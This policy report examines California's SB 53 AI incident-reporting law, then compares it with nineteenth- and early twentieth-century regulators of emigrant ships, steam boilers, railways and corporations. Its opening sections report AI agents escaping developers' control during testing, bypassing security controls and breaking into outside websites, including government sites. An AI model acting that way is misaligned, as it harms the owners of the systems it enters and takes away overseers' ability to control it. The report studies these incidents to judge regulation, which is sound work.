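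The September complaint is easier to check. In May OpenAI had published a new document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet SB 53's requirements. In it the company committed to assess each new model for hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign a risk tier from one to three in each category. The Midas Project found no such tiers in the safety reports for three later releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, also writes that the reports had no sections matching the four categories.

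OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It said it had assessed the models under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it called the "foundation" of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices lined up with legal requirements. This does not fully answer the complaint because, according to the Midas Project, the older policy has no assessment for loss of control, which is what happened in July with agents running partly on a GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI might have a better defence if it had assigned the tiers privately and never promised to publish them. It would still have to show that its public reports contained the summaries of catastrophic risk assessments that SB 53 requires.

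These complaints are the best evidence that SB 53 has added something, because without it the Midas Project could have accused OpenAI only of breaking a promise, not of breaking the law. But a small nonprofit did the checking, using public documents. ARI had predicted in 2025 that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

### Where did the information come from instead?

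The victim of the break-in was the first to describe it publicly, followed by OpenAI. Neither SB 53 nor any other law in force required AI developers to disclose such events to the public, according to KQED, although California does require hacked companies to disclose data breaches. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

More incidents came to light over the following months. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by September 30 OpenAI had notified 100 outside organizations about "misaligned activity" by its models. The notices covered cases in which a model had bypassed security controls, might have made an online service less available, or had otherwise harmed a website or service. OpenAI's models had entered several websites without permission, including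 Australian and American government sites. Reuters reported an earlier case, from May, in which OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

The break-in was therefore the best known of many incidents that fell just below SB 53's legal threshold. One such incident might be bad luck, but a long series suggests that the law's definition leaves out the most common way frontier models were causing trouble in 2026.

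METR's investigation, carried out with the research group Redwood Research, produced much of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour. The investigators needed OpenAI's permission, and the company limited what they could study. They could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, they also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively the company had responded. They could therefore explain what the agents did but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner, which a regulator would also need to know.

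OpenAI later fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them confirmed that they had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research, Duball reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. SB 53's whistleblower rules may do little in a case like this because they do not cover reports to outside evaluators, even though those evaluators did much of the investigating in 2026.

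Other states had to ask for information as well. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that Pennsylvania had joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers about the breach. California's reporting law had given it no obvious head start on this incident over states without such a law.

### The attorney general's subpoena and lawsuit

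California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena by October 2. A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, which is a stronger information-gathering power than any SB 53 gives Cal OES. In response, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state's complaint.

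That figure suggests how much SB 53's definition can miss. Unless somebody was injured, each of those events would count only if it met every test in the definition's fourth part. However, the figure comes from one side in a lawsuit, and "lost control" could cover anything from a brief escape that harmed nobody to a serious attack.

In his complaint, California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The complaint says the company provided "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes this. According to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, company spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office to share information. He also said that the suit singled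 out OpenAI for a problem that every major lab had identified. If Bonta's account is right, even a power to demand answers may yield little in its first six weeks when a company resists.

The state sued on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled customers and the public about its safeguards. By his account, the attack was "entirely foreseeable", and OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before it that agents had already escaped.

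The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, a long-standing legal doctrine against conduct that endangers or disrupts a community. The title page does not cite SB 53. Barmann's account of the suit lists the same two claims.

SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles the duty in SB 53 to follow a published framework. But the state did not build its case openly around SB 53, for good practical reasons. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Under the older laws, Bonta can ask the court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, and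 he does not have to prove that the break-in was a critical safety incident.

Others can also sue under the older laws. Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, prepared their own case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX the same month. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Like the state, the nonprofits are asking for court orders.

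The positions of California's two offices are in some tension. Cal OES judged the break-in too minor to require a short confidential report, while Bonta's office told a court that it showed a danger to any product or service that relies on a computer system or internet connection. Both offices can be right in law because they were applying different tests. Together, though, their positions mean that the state sued over an event that did not have to be reported.

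California learned that the reporting trigger in *California SB 53* (2025) was too narrow when the trigger missed the break-in. The law's opening findings declare the Legislature's intent to "create more transparency", but Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough", according to ARI. After the break-in, his office defended the law as "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Wiener had told KQED in July that the law was strong, but later told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Even OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, called for a stronger SB 53.

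### What the first yearly report could settle

The first annual report from Cal OES, expected in 2027, should help show whether developers filed any incident reports in 2026. If they did, officials may have learned more from SB 53 than the public record suggests, and the Hugging Face case would be an important gap in a system that otherwise worked.

A count of zero would be harder to interpret. It could mean that no event met the definition, that companies read the definition in their own favour, or that someone failed to report. Cal OES cannot inspect developers to find out which. A count of incidents also cannot show whether the confidential summaries of internal risks gave the state any warning before July.

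The lawsuit may reveal more than the yearly report does. If the case goes ahead, Bonta's lawyers can demand documents and question OpenAI's employees under oath, and some of that evidence could become public.

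## How could a reporting duty lead to stronger powers?

California learned in 2026 that its reporting trigger was too narrow, but knowing about a gap does not give an agency the power to close it. Historians and political scientists have several explanations of how agencies gain authority after learning of a problem, and several of why many never do. These explanations predict different things, so we can use evidence from older regimes to help choose between them.

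### MacDonagh's five stages

One influential explanation gives inspectors the main role. In *The Nineteenth-Century Revolution in Government* (1958), Oliver MacDonagh tried to explain why the British state took on so many new tasks in that century. He built on a small case from his *Emigration and the State, 1833–55* (1955), the Passenger Acts, which set standards for ships carrying emigrants to North America. Corrigan's *State Formation and Moral Regulation in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (1977) summarizes MacDonagh's model in five stages, and the Passenger Acts illustrate each one.

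1. Somebody exposes an evil and the public demands a ban, but opponents bargain it down to a weak law. Parliament had repealed the early Passenger Acts in 1827 and passed a new one in 1828. It limited crowding and set minimum supplies of food and water, but left enforcement to customs officers, according to Dunkley (1980), in *Emigration and the State, 1803–1842*. Lord Tenterden, a senior judge, blocked a clause that would have let two magistrates impose penalties quickly.
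2. New scandals show that the law is not working, so the government appoints specialist officers. Lieutenant Low, a naval officer, started work at Liverpool in May 1833 and sent the Colonial Office 18 reports by the end of November.
3. The officers' reports feed demands for a fuller law and a central office to run it. The 1835 Act cut the passenger limit, so that a 400-ton ship could carry 240 people instead of 300. In 1840 a new commission took charge of the officers, and the 1842 Act named them as its enforcers and spelled out their powers.
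4. The officers realize that they have defined the problem too narrowly and that no single law will end it. In 1842 the commissioners admitted that when 200 or 300 people were boarding with their own bags of food, many shortages would escape "the most vigilant attention". Low and a colleague at Cork had also raised problems that arose during the voyage, such as disorder and epidemics.
5. The officers gain discretion over how to apply the law, and government oversight of the trade becomes permanent. The 1855 Act had 103 clauses, against seven in 1828.

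The service had at most 20 to 30 officers, nearly all of them naval men on half pay, and most of the public had probably never heard of it. Yet even Dunkley, who disputes much of MacDonagh's account, concludes that the officers pushed the commissioners into proposing a broader law in 1842 than the commissioners had intended. The theory depends on evidence of this kind, in which a later law contains what officials asked for after seeing the earlier one fail. Evidence that powers grew without such requests would count against it.

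The comparison with AI has a weakness. The Passenger Acts imposed binding standards from the start, but no one reliably checked whether ships met them. Reporting-first laws collect information but don't set such standards. Low also went to the docks himself, whereas California's emergency office hears mainly from developers. A company may report a failure, but it has little reason to add that the law is too weak. New York's office is better placed to discover such weaknesses because it can send companies questions and add reporting duties.

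### Was growth really automatic?

MacDonagh thought that administration grew "beyond the control or comprehension of anyone in particular". The historian Jenifer Hart objected in 1965 that this left out people and their ideas. According to *Laissez Faire in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, a survey of the debate on a libertarian website, Hart gave much of the credit to followers of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who campaigned for reforms and helped to design them. Another critic, Henry Parris, accepted that MacDonagh's model fitted emigrant ships, but according to Corrigan he thought it did not fit ten other branches of government.

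Much of the pressure to regulate even emigrant ships came from outsiders. In 1827 A. C. Buchanan, a merchant in the trade, sent the Colonial Office a plan for regulating it. Quebec's grand jury complained that defrauded emigrants became a burden and endangered residents' health, and the mayor of Liverpool asked the government for help before it sent Low. Dunkley's account therefore supports a more modest version of MacDonagh's theory, in which inspectors shape new laws but others create much of the demand for them.

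Hart also argued that nobody could test MacDonagh's claim that "intolerable" evils lead to reform. If a danger continued without reform, MacDonagh could reply that people had evidently tolerated it. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* illustrates the problem with boiler explosions, which killed 390 people on land between 1863 and 1868, compared with 244 railway passengers killed in accidents. The Home Office and the Board of Trade each argued that boilers were the other's responsibility. Bills for government inspection failed in 1869 and 1870, and Parliament did not act until 1882, when deaths were past their peak.

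The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 was close to a pure reporting-first law. It required explosions to be reported to the Board of Trade, which could then order an inquiry. The Act did not provide for inspecting boilers beforehand or certifying the people who ran them. From 1884 the Board published yearly reports, but these mostly described individual accidents and seldom suggested reforms. Bills for compulsory inspection, certification or insurance all failed during the 1880s. The next Act, in 1890, extended the same rules to more boilers without strengthening them.

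Having inspectors did not guarantee stronger powers either. MacDonagh, quoted in Bartrip's *British Government Inspection, 1832–1875* (1982), called appointing them "a step of immense, if unforeseen, consequences", but there were often too few of them to enforce existing laws. On February 16, 1871, an MP called the Workshops Act "in many places altogether a dead letter", according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament. The Home Secretary, Henry Bruce, replied that inspecting all workshops would take many more inspectors. When the same MP complained again two years later, Bruce blamed "an unusual degree of sickness among the sub-Inspectors" (Hansard, February 14, 1873).

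The emigration service, MacDonagh's own example, had the same trouble. The government doubled the Liverpool staff in 1851–52, but it remained too small, and the Treasury pressed for savings. The service grew for about two decades and then shrank. When the commission closed in 1872, the few remaining officers moved to the Board of Trade.

Counting new laws can hide this kind of stagnation. Bartrip (1983), in *State Intervention in Mid-Nineteenth Century Britain*, lists Acts on chimney sweeps from 1788, 1834, 1840, 1864 and 1875. This series could show steady strengthening, as an admirer of MacDonagh might argue, or it could show that the first four Acts had not worked. A better test of growth is whether officials gained binding powers and had the staff to use them.

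### Four other routes to power

An agency can win powers by becoming known for understanding a problem better than anyone else. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter traced how the US Post Office and Department of Agriculture gained freedom to make policy in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, after their officials had built reputations for expertise and alliances with outside groups. On this view, even weak information powers are valuable if an agency turns what it learns into analysis that others rely on. If the theory is right, lawmakers, courts and journalists should be citing an agency's work before it gains new authority. The theory would be wrong if agencies gained powers just as often when nobody trusted their work. The Board of Trade's descriptive boiler reports gave outsiders little reason to see it as an authority on prevention.

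A law can also create groups that want to defend or extend it. Political scientists call this policy feedback. American pensioners, for example, became a powerful lobby partly because Social Security gave them something to protect. In 1834 a correspondent told the colonial secretary that Low's work had "greatly relieved" the parish in Liverpool, presumably because fewer stranded emigrants needed support. In Illinois, the yearly audits will create a market for auditors, who will have a reason to defend the requirement.

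Policy feedback can also work against stronger powers. In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn founded an association of Manchester steam users to inspect members' boilers, partly to remove what he called "any pretence for Government inspection". Insurance companies soon offered inspections as well, but in 1870 these private bodies inspected fewer than 20,000 of the country's estimated 100,000 to 200,000 boilers. They still had a business to protect, and their opposition largely explains why the inspection bills of the 1880s failed. Bartrip concludes that the Manchester association almost certainly delayed state intervention. Policy feedback is a good explanation for the growth of powers only where a reporting law created or strengthened the groups that campaigned for the next law. If the campaigners were the same people as before, the first law may have made little difference.

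Stronger powers can come faster after a disaster. John Kingdon, another political scientist, argued that major policy changes tend to happen when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood come together, often only briefly. Thomas Birkland studied how disasters can create such openings by suddenly drawing attention to a problem. An existing agency can help by having a proposal ready. If this theory is right, new powers will come soon after disasters and follow plans already drawn up. Evidence that new powers usually came in quiet years would count against it.

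The 1882 boiler law shows why it matters who has a plan ready. An explosion at Batley in Yorkshire had killed 16 people, and Hugh Mason, a mill owner and the president of the Manchester association, sponsored the bill that became law. The disaster helped to produce the law, which did not interfere with the association's inspection work. California had a similar opportunity after the Hugging Face break-in, but SB 53 had not given Cal OES the job of preparing proposals.

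Finally, prosecutors can bring cases over false or missing reports. Proving that a company missed a deadline or lied on a form is usually easier than proving that its technology was unreasonably dangerous. Accurate reports can also help injured people. Trade unions supported the boiler law partly because an official inquiry could establish whose neglect had caused an explosion, and an Act of 1880 had made it easier to hold employers liable for such neglect.

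A court order binds only the company in the case, so this route leads to general powers only if lawmakers respond. Failed cases can set an agency back, and Low believed that unsuccessful prosecutions "tended to weaken" his authority. Successful ones might reduce the demand for a stronger regulator, because Bartrip argues that Victorian reformers turned to inspectors partly because the courts had failed to protect people from new industrial dangers. The theory would gain support if new binding rules followed proven reporting offences. Evidence that companies paid fines for years while the rules stayed the same would weaken it.

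### Why reporting can lead nowhere

Murray Edelman, a political scientist writing in the 1960s, argued that laws can reassure the public without protecting it much. People hear that the government has acted and stop paying attention, while organized businesses continue to influence how officials apply the law. If Edelman was right, campaigning should fade after a reporting law passes, even where the harm continues. The boiler case does not fit this well. Unions kept asking for certification and backing new bills after 1882, but they had less influence than their opponents.

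An agency that gets most of its information from the companies it oversees is at particular risk of capture, which means coming to serve those companies. There were hints of this on the emigrant docks. At Londonderry, merchants and shippers put forward a Lieutenant Ramsay, who commanded a river steamer in the port, and the government chose him over the mayor's candidate. MacDonagh also saw some reason to think that a Lieutenant Hodder was popular at Liverpool because his enforcement was lenient.

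Signs of capture would include an agency narrowing its definitions at companies' request or opposing new powers that its own evidence supported. Agreeing with a company, as Cal OES did with OpenAI over the break-in, is much weaker evidence, because the agency may only be following the wording of the law.

Officials may also mistake a lack of reports for a lack of danger. Belfast had no inspections before 1831, yet the Customs commissioners believed that the rest of Ireland was doing well. The emigration officers' first reports proved them wrong. Conversely, better reporting can make a danger seem to grow. Recorded boiler explosions rose from two in the first decade of the century to 483 in the 1860s, partly because people were using more boilers and partly because record-keeping had improved. Missing reports would be a persuasive explanation for stagnation where lawmakers cited low numbers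 as a reason to do nothing and another source, such as insurance claims or coroners' records, later revealed unreported accidents.

### What the historical cases can test

Several of these explanations could be true at once. The histories of other industries, starting with the railways, can test five predictions:

1. If inspectors drive growth, agencies that can see for themselves should gain binding powers more often than agencies that rely on companies' reports.
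2. If disasters drive growth, new powers should cluster in the year or two after them. If expertise matters more, agencies should also gain powers in quiet periods.
3. If agencies learn from reports and lawmakers listen, new powers should match what the agencies had already requested. If industry has more influence, they should look more like its own proposals.
4. If private inspection takes the place of public regulation, state powers should come later in industries that already have private inspectors.
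5. If officials mistake silence for safety, years of low numbers should lead lawmakers to leave a law alone or withdraw it, even where nobody has checked whether companies are reporting.

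## How did railway regulators move from accident reports to binding orders?

Britain's railway inspectors began collecting accident reports in 1840, but the government could not order basic safety equipment on existing lines until 1889. By then most large companies had installed much of it. In the United States, by contrast, Congress required new equipment in 1893, 17 years before federal officials could investigate crashes.

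### The first inspectors and the power over new lines

Parliament began with a law that mainly gave the government power to gather information. The *Railway Regulation Act 1840*, reproduced by the legal database vLex, required companies to give the Board of Trade, the government's commerce department, a month's notice before opening a line. The Board could demand reports of all accidents that caused injury, and it could send inspectors to examine tracks, stations and engines. Nobody could become an inspector within a year of being a railway director or officer. The Board could reject a company's by-laws, but it could not keep a line closed even if an inspector found the line dangerous.

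The Peel Web, a history website, reproduces some of the first returns, which show 28 accidents and 22 deaths in the last five months of 1840, then 29 accidents and 24 deaths in the whole of 1841. The monthly rates of both had more than halved before the Board could order any company to take safety measures. But five months is a short baseline, and the Board had not asked for reports of accidents that were "not of a public nature", which may have left out many injuries to workers.

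The first important binding power came two years after the first reporting law. Under the *Railway Regulation Act 1842*, if an inspector reported that a new line would endanger the public, the Board of Trade could postpone its opening by a month at a time until the company fixed the problem. A company that opened the line anyway owed a penalty of £20 a day. In 1858, for example, a Board inspector advised against opening a line to Ballynahinch in Ireland because the works were incomplete.

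The 1842 Act also improved accident reporting. Companies had 48 hours to notify the Board of an accident that seriously injured a member of the public. The Board could demand returns of serious accidents in which nobody was hurt, so it could learn from near misses, which SB 53 mostly leaves out. Courts could not use these returns as evidence, so companies had less reason to hide the facts.

Three passages in the Act, on branch lines, heavier wagons and gates at level crossings, each justify a new rule with the words "Experience has shown". The Act doesn't specify whose experience this was, but two years of inspections are a likely source.

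### An inspector who did not want binding powers

The Board of Trade could postpone a line's opening, but once the line opened, the company could run it however it liked. Captain Douglas Galton of the Royal Engineers wrote the Board's *Report upon the Accidents which have occurred on Railways* for 1856, a year in which 281 people died. Inspectors had looked into 71 accidents and attributed only three entirely to circumstances nobody could have guarded against, and only six entirely to the negligence of junior staff. Galton concluded that managers could have prevented most of the accidents but had failed to "through negligence or false economy".

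Yet Galton opposed compulsion. He thought railways were too complicated for Parliament to prescribe how to run them, and that a fixed standard would hold back improvements. He also thought it would relieve managers of responsibility without really placing it on anyone else. Galton wanted a competent, impartial officer to hold a public inquiry into every important accident and publish the results quickly. Inspectors could already visit the scene of an accident, but relied on the company's goodwill to learn anything more.

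In MacDonagh's model, officials who see a law fail will ask for a stronger one. But Galton asked only for more power to gather information.

Parliament granted most of this request 14 years later. The *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871* (Irish Statute Book) let inspectors summon railway staff, demand answers and read company documents. After a serious accident, the Board could order a hearing in open court with witnesses under oath, and it had to publish every inquiry report. Companies now had to report every derailment or collision involving a passenger train, even if nobody was hurt. But the Act denied inspectors "any powers of interference in the affairs of any company".

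### Publicity, with some pressure behind it

The next laws required reports on three safety measures. Under the block system, no train may enter a section of track until the train ahead has left it. Interlocking connects the levers for signals and points (the movable rails that switch a train between tracks) so a signalman cannot set them in conflict. Continuous brakes work along the whole train from a single control, and automatic ones also come on if the train breaks apart.

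The *Railway Regulation Act (Returns of Signal Arrangements, Working, & C.) 1873* made each company report every year how many of its junctions and sidings met the inspectors' usual requirements, how many did not, and how much of its track used the block system. In 1878 Parliament added twice-yearly returns on brakes.

Lord Henniker, who introduced the 1878 bill for the government, told the Lords that the earlier returns had worked because publicity gave companies an incentive to improve. The first two rows of the table come from his speech. The third comes from an 1886 speech to the Commons by A. J. Mundella, the minister in charge of the Board of Trade. Both speeches are in Hansard.

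| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of points interlocked at ten large companies | 29–40% in 1873 | 75% in 1876 |
| Train accidents | 251 in 1873 | 182 in 1877 |
| Passengers killed while travelling | 76 in 1874 | 6 in 1885 |

Mundella added that the block system covered 9,583 of the 10,479 miles of double track (about 91%) by the end of 1885. So safety equipment had spread widely before the Board could order it on existing lines.

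The fall in passenger deaths is less impressive than it looks in the table, because 1874 was a very bad year and 1885 an unusually good one. Seventeen passengers died in 1875 and 31 in 1884. Workers were in far more danger, and 6,584 of them died in 11 years.

Publicity was one reason companies installed the new equipment, but some of the Board's apparent persuasion depended on a threat. When a company asked Parliament for new powers, such as permission to extend its line, the Board could hold up the request until the company improved its old track. Joseph Chamberlain, an earlier minister, had forced a badly equipped railway to install interlocking this way. Francis Channing, a backbench MP who campaigned for railway workers, called the method "stratagem and obstruction" and wanted Parliament to give the Board the power openly.

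Channing also thought the returns were untrustworthy. The Somerset and Dorset Railway had told the Board that it used the block system on its single line. After a fatal accident in February 1886, an investigation found that an official in Bath had been arranging by telegraph where trains would pass each other, a danger the return had concealed.

Persuasion was least effective on brakes. The Board had sent companies a circular about them as early as 1844, and in August 1877 it set out the conditions that a safe brake should meet. But in December 1878 the government admitted that most of the brakes fitted to carriages that year didn't meet those conditions, according to Hansard. The next year, Hansard records, a speaker in the Lords said that continuous brakes might have prevented or reduced the severity of 952 of the 1,234 accidents that inspectors had investigated between 1870 and 1876.

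By then the Board had ample evidence to justify compelling the railways to act. A royal commission recommended stronger powers in 1877, and Chamberlain included them in a bill in 1884, but neither led to a law. Channing introduced another bill in 1886. Railway directors in the Commons answered that companies were already adopting the equipment, that poor lines could not afford it, and that orders from the Board would weaken managers' sense of responsibility. Even Mundella was reluctant to take on all the duties in the bill. The Commons sent it to a committee, and it never became law.

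### Armagh

On June 12, 1889, a crowded Sunday school excursion train stalled near the top of a hill outside Armagh, Ireland. The official in charge decided to divide the train and take the front part ahead first. The train had continuous brakes, but they were not automatic, so they stopped holding the rear ten vehicles once the crew uncoupled them. Only a hand brake and some stones under the wheels then held those vehicles. They rolled back about a mile and a half and hit the next train, killing 80 people by the final count and injuring about 260.

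Six days later Channing asked Sir Michael Hicks Beach, who now ran the Board of Trade, to introduce a law at once. He cited official returns, which showed that 18% of the rolling stock on English lines still had no continuous brakes and another 22% had brakes that did not meet the Board's conditions. In Scotland, 40% of vehicles had no continuous brakes. According to Hansard, Hicks Beach confirmed the figures but said he would wait for the inspector's findings. If they showed that an automatic brake would have made the difference, he would consider a bill that session.

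Major-General C. S. Hutchinson's report followed on July 8. He wrote in the Board of Trade's *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* that an automatic brake would "in all human probability" have prevented the collision. The block system would have made it less deadly, because the second train would still have been standing at Armagh station. The Board had long required the block system on new lines, but this one had opened in 1864, before that requirement. According to an MP's question in Hansard, the company used the system on only 23 of its 518 miles. Hutchinson raised the "grave question" of whether the Board needed the power to impose the block system on old lines as well.

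The *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* became law on August 30, 79 days after the disaster. The Board could now order any company to adopt the block system, interlocking and continuous brakes by a set date. It first had to consider the railway's traffic and hear from the company. If a company disobeyed, the Board could ask the Railway and Canal Commission, a specialist tribunal, to enforce the order. The Act also let companies borrow to pay for the work.

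The disaster largely explains why the law passed in 1889, since similar proposals had failed for 12 years. Much of the law's content came from the earlier reporting. The Act required brakes to work instantly, come on by themselves if the connection failed, work on every vehicle, be in daily use and be durable, the same points on which companies had been reporting since 1878. When Hicks Beach defended the bill in the Commons on August 2, he went through the accident reports for 1888 and pointed out crashes that the new powers could have prevented, according to Hansard. The returns also showed which companies lagged behind. The Lords heard that most passenger vehicles already had continuous brakes but that some companies were "backward", according to Hansard.

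Strong opposition kept safer couplings, the links between wagons, out of the law despite evidence of the danger. Workers had to step between wagons to join them and were often crushed by the buffers. Galton had described the danger and suggested better designs in his report on 1856, when 12 workers died this way. Hicks Beach's first bill included clauses on couplings, but on July 23 he told MPs that "very large and persistent opposition" had made it impossible to pass them that year, according to Hansard. He withdrew the bill and introduced a shorter one without those clauses. One supporter blamed the owners of private wagons more than the railways. Officials had argued for safer couplings for as long as they had argued for better brakes, but the Armagh accident did not strengthen the case for couplings.

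The Board used its new power with some flexibility. In November 1890 it offered a small Welsh railway an order with exemptions, according to the railway heritage site Festipedia (*Day Log/1890-11-14*). The railway had been running 70 to 85 slate wagons behind the passenger carriages, and the Board's inspector insisted on the block system and better brakes.

Railway workers gained protection more slowly. The 1889 Act only required companies to report when staff whose work affected safety had worked excessive hours. The *Railway Regulation Act, 1893*, in the Irish Statute Book, then let the Board issue orders about those hours. This looks like a direct step from gathering information to issuing binding orders, although a strike in Scotland over long hours had also put pressure on Parliament. According to Esbester's *Business, the State, and Railway Employee*, another Act in 1900 let the Board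 make general safety rules to protect railway employees.

### The Massachusetts commission

Massachusetts deliberately relied on publicity. Charles Francis Adams Jr. had made his name with an exposé of the corrupt struggle for control of the Erie Railroad. He wanted expert commissions, independent of party politics, to represent the public. *Adams Jr., Charles Francis (1835-1915)*, an encyclopedia entry, describes how he lobbied for such a commission in Massachusetts, won a seat on it in 1869 and ran it for ten years.

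The three commissioners had little formal power, so they investigated, published their findings and tried to shame or persuade the companies. The historian Thomas McCraw called their agency the "sunshine commission" in *Prophets of Regulation* (1984). After a collision at Revere killed 29 people in August 1871, Adams pressed the railways to adopt better brakes and signals, mainly by persuasion.

The legislature strengthened the commission's powers over rates, equipment and services in 1911, according to SNAC's *Massachusetts. Board of Railroad Commissioners*, an entry in a directory of archives. By then Adams had been off the commission for more than 30 years, and other states had given their commissions strong powers over rates. The change is therefore weak evidence that publicity in the 1870s led to authority later. Adams's success may even have reduced the demand for binding powers, as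 long as companies usually followed the commission's advice.

### Safety at the Interstate Commerce Commission

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887, mainly to deal with unfair railway rates. The law prohibited unreasonable charges and let the commission issue orders, but it needed the courts to enforce them. On safety, the commission could do little more than gather information, so its safety powers developed differently from its powers over rates.

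In December 1892 President Benjamin Harrison quoted the commission's safety statistics to Congress. In the year to June 1891, 2,660 railway employees had died and 26,140 had been injured. Coupling and uncoupling cars accounted for nearly 16% of the deaths and over 36% of the injuries. Harrison had been asking for a law since 1889, and Lorenzo Coffin, a former Iowa railroad commissioner, had campaigned for one for years.

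Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act in March 1893. It required automatic couplers, which join cars without a worker stepping between them, and enough power brakes for the engineer to control the train. Companies had until 1898 to comply, and the commission later extended the deadline to August 1900. Total employee deaths had not been falling before the law. In the year to June 1893, 2,727 employees died, slightly more than in the year to June 1891. Coupling deaths then fell from more than 400 a year to fewer than 200 by 1902, even though the railways employed more people.

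This is the clearest American case of reports contributing to a binding rule. The statistics showed a common cause of injury and a device that could prevent it. But Congress wrote the safety rule itself. The commission's role was mostly to grant extensions and pass evidence of violations to prosecutors, so it gained much less power than the Board of Trade had in 1889.

Congress later improved the commission's information. A March 1901 law required railways to report collisions, derailments and injuries every month under oath. As in Britain, injured people could not use the reports in lawsuits for damages. In May 1910 Congress let the commission investigate serious accidents itself, question witnesses and publish its findings. Simple counts had been enough to make the case for automatic couplers, because thousands of workers were hurt in much the same way. Collisions were rarer and had more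 varied causes, so officials needed to find out why each one happened. Even after 1910, the commission could only recommend remedies. Congress did not let it order automatic train-stopping devices until 1920.

### Rate powers lost and restored

The commission's authority over rates grew for a different reason. During its first decade, the commission assumed that if it found a rate unreasonable, it could say what the railway should charge instead. In May 1897, in a case about freight rates to southern cities, the Supreme Court held that Congress had never granted that power.

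In November the Court decided a second case, about railways that charged more for freight to Troy, Alabama, than to Montgomery, which was farther away. The commission had ordered them to stop. The Court sided with the railways, ruling that competition at Montgomery could justify the difference. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote in dissent that the commission could still make reports and issue protests, but that the courts had "shorn" it "of authority to do anything of an effective character". The courts had in effect turned it into something close to a reporting-first regulator.

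The commission asked Congress to fix the law, and shippers angry about rising charges also pressed for change. President Theodore Roosevelt took up the cause, and in June 1906 the Hepburn Act let the commission set maximum rates after a complaint and a hearing. Its orders now took effect unless a court suspended them, so Congress had given the commission more authority than it had claimed before 1897.

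Congress had meant the commission to restrain rates from the start, and shippers had already seen it try before the Hepburn Act. The commission's reports and complaints probably helped it gain stronger powers, but an account that starts in its weak years after 1897 could make it look like a reporting regime that earned them. California's emergency office has no similar power to recover.

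## How did regulators of corporations, coal mines and investment advisers gain their powers?

Congress gave three later regulators much weaker powers than it had given the Interstate Commerce Commission. The Bureau of Corporations (1903) and the Bureau of Mines (1910) could do little except gather and publish information. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which began overseeing investment advisers in 1940, had a register of advisers and a rule against fraud. Congress added stronger powers in all three fields, after 11, 42 and 20 years respectively, but the Bureau of Corporations itself never received them.

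### The Bureau of Corporations

Theodore Roosevelt thought that the government should supervise big companies rather than break them all up. As a first step, Congress created the Bureau of Corporations in February 1903. Its job was to investigate and publish reports on companies that did business across state lines, except railways and other carriers, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*. The Bureau could compel companies to provide evidence, but it could not order them to change anything. Winerman (2003), in *The Origins of the FTC*, explains that the president could publicize its findings or use them to recommend new laws.

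The Bureau's first report was on meat packing. The Justice Department was already investigating the packers, and Roosevelt had the Bureau share its files with the department's lawyers. In 1906 a court ruled that the government could not prosecute the individual defendants because they had given the Bureau this information under conditions amounting to compulsion. An agency can therefore spoil a criminal case by collecting the evidence first, unless the law settles in advance how prosecutors may use it.

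The next big report, in May 1906, was much more successful. The Bureau found that railways were charging Standard Oil, the dominant oil refiner, secret low rates, many of them clearly unlawful. Roosevelt told Congress in a *Special Message* (1906), reproduced by the American Presidency Project, that the company gained at least $750,000 a year this way. The railways withdrew most of the secret rates soon after the Bureau discovered them.

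Publicity had little effect on some of the practices the Bureau found, because they were already public. Standard Oil benefited from openly published rates, which the railways could defend as legal. In New England, some railways' refusal to share charges with other lines kept competitors out, which Roosevelt estimated cost consumers $300,000 to $400,000 a year. He argued that the only remedy was to let the Interstate Commerce Commission replace a bad rate with a proper one.

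Congress did so that June in the Hepburn Act. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC 2003), which later took over the Bureau's work, the Bureau's recommendations became part of the Act. The report helped a campaign that shippers had begun, and the Act gave the new powers to the Interstate Commerce Commission, not to the Bureau.

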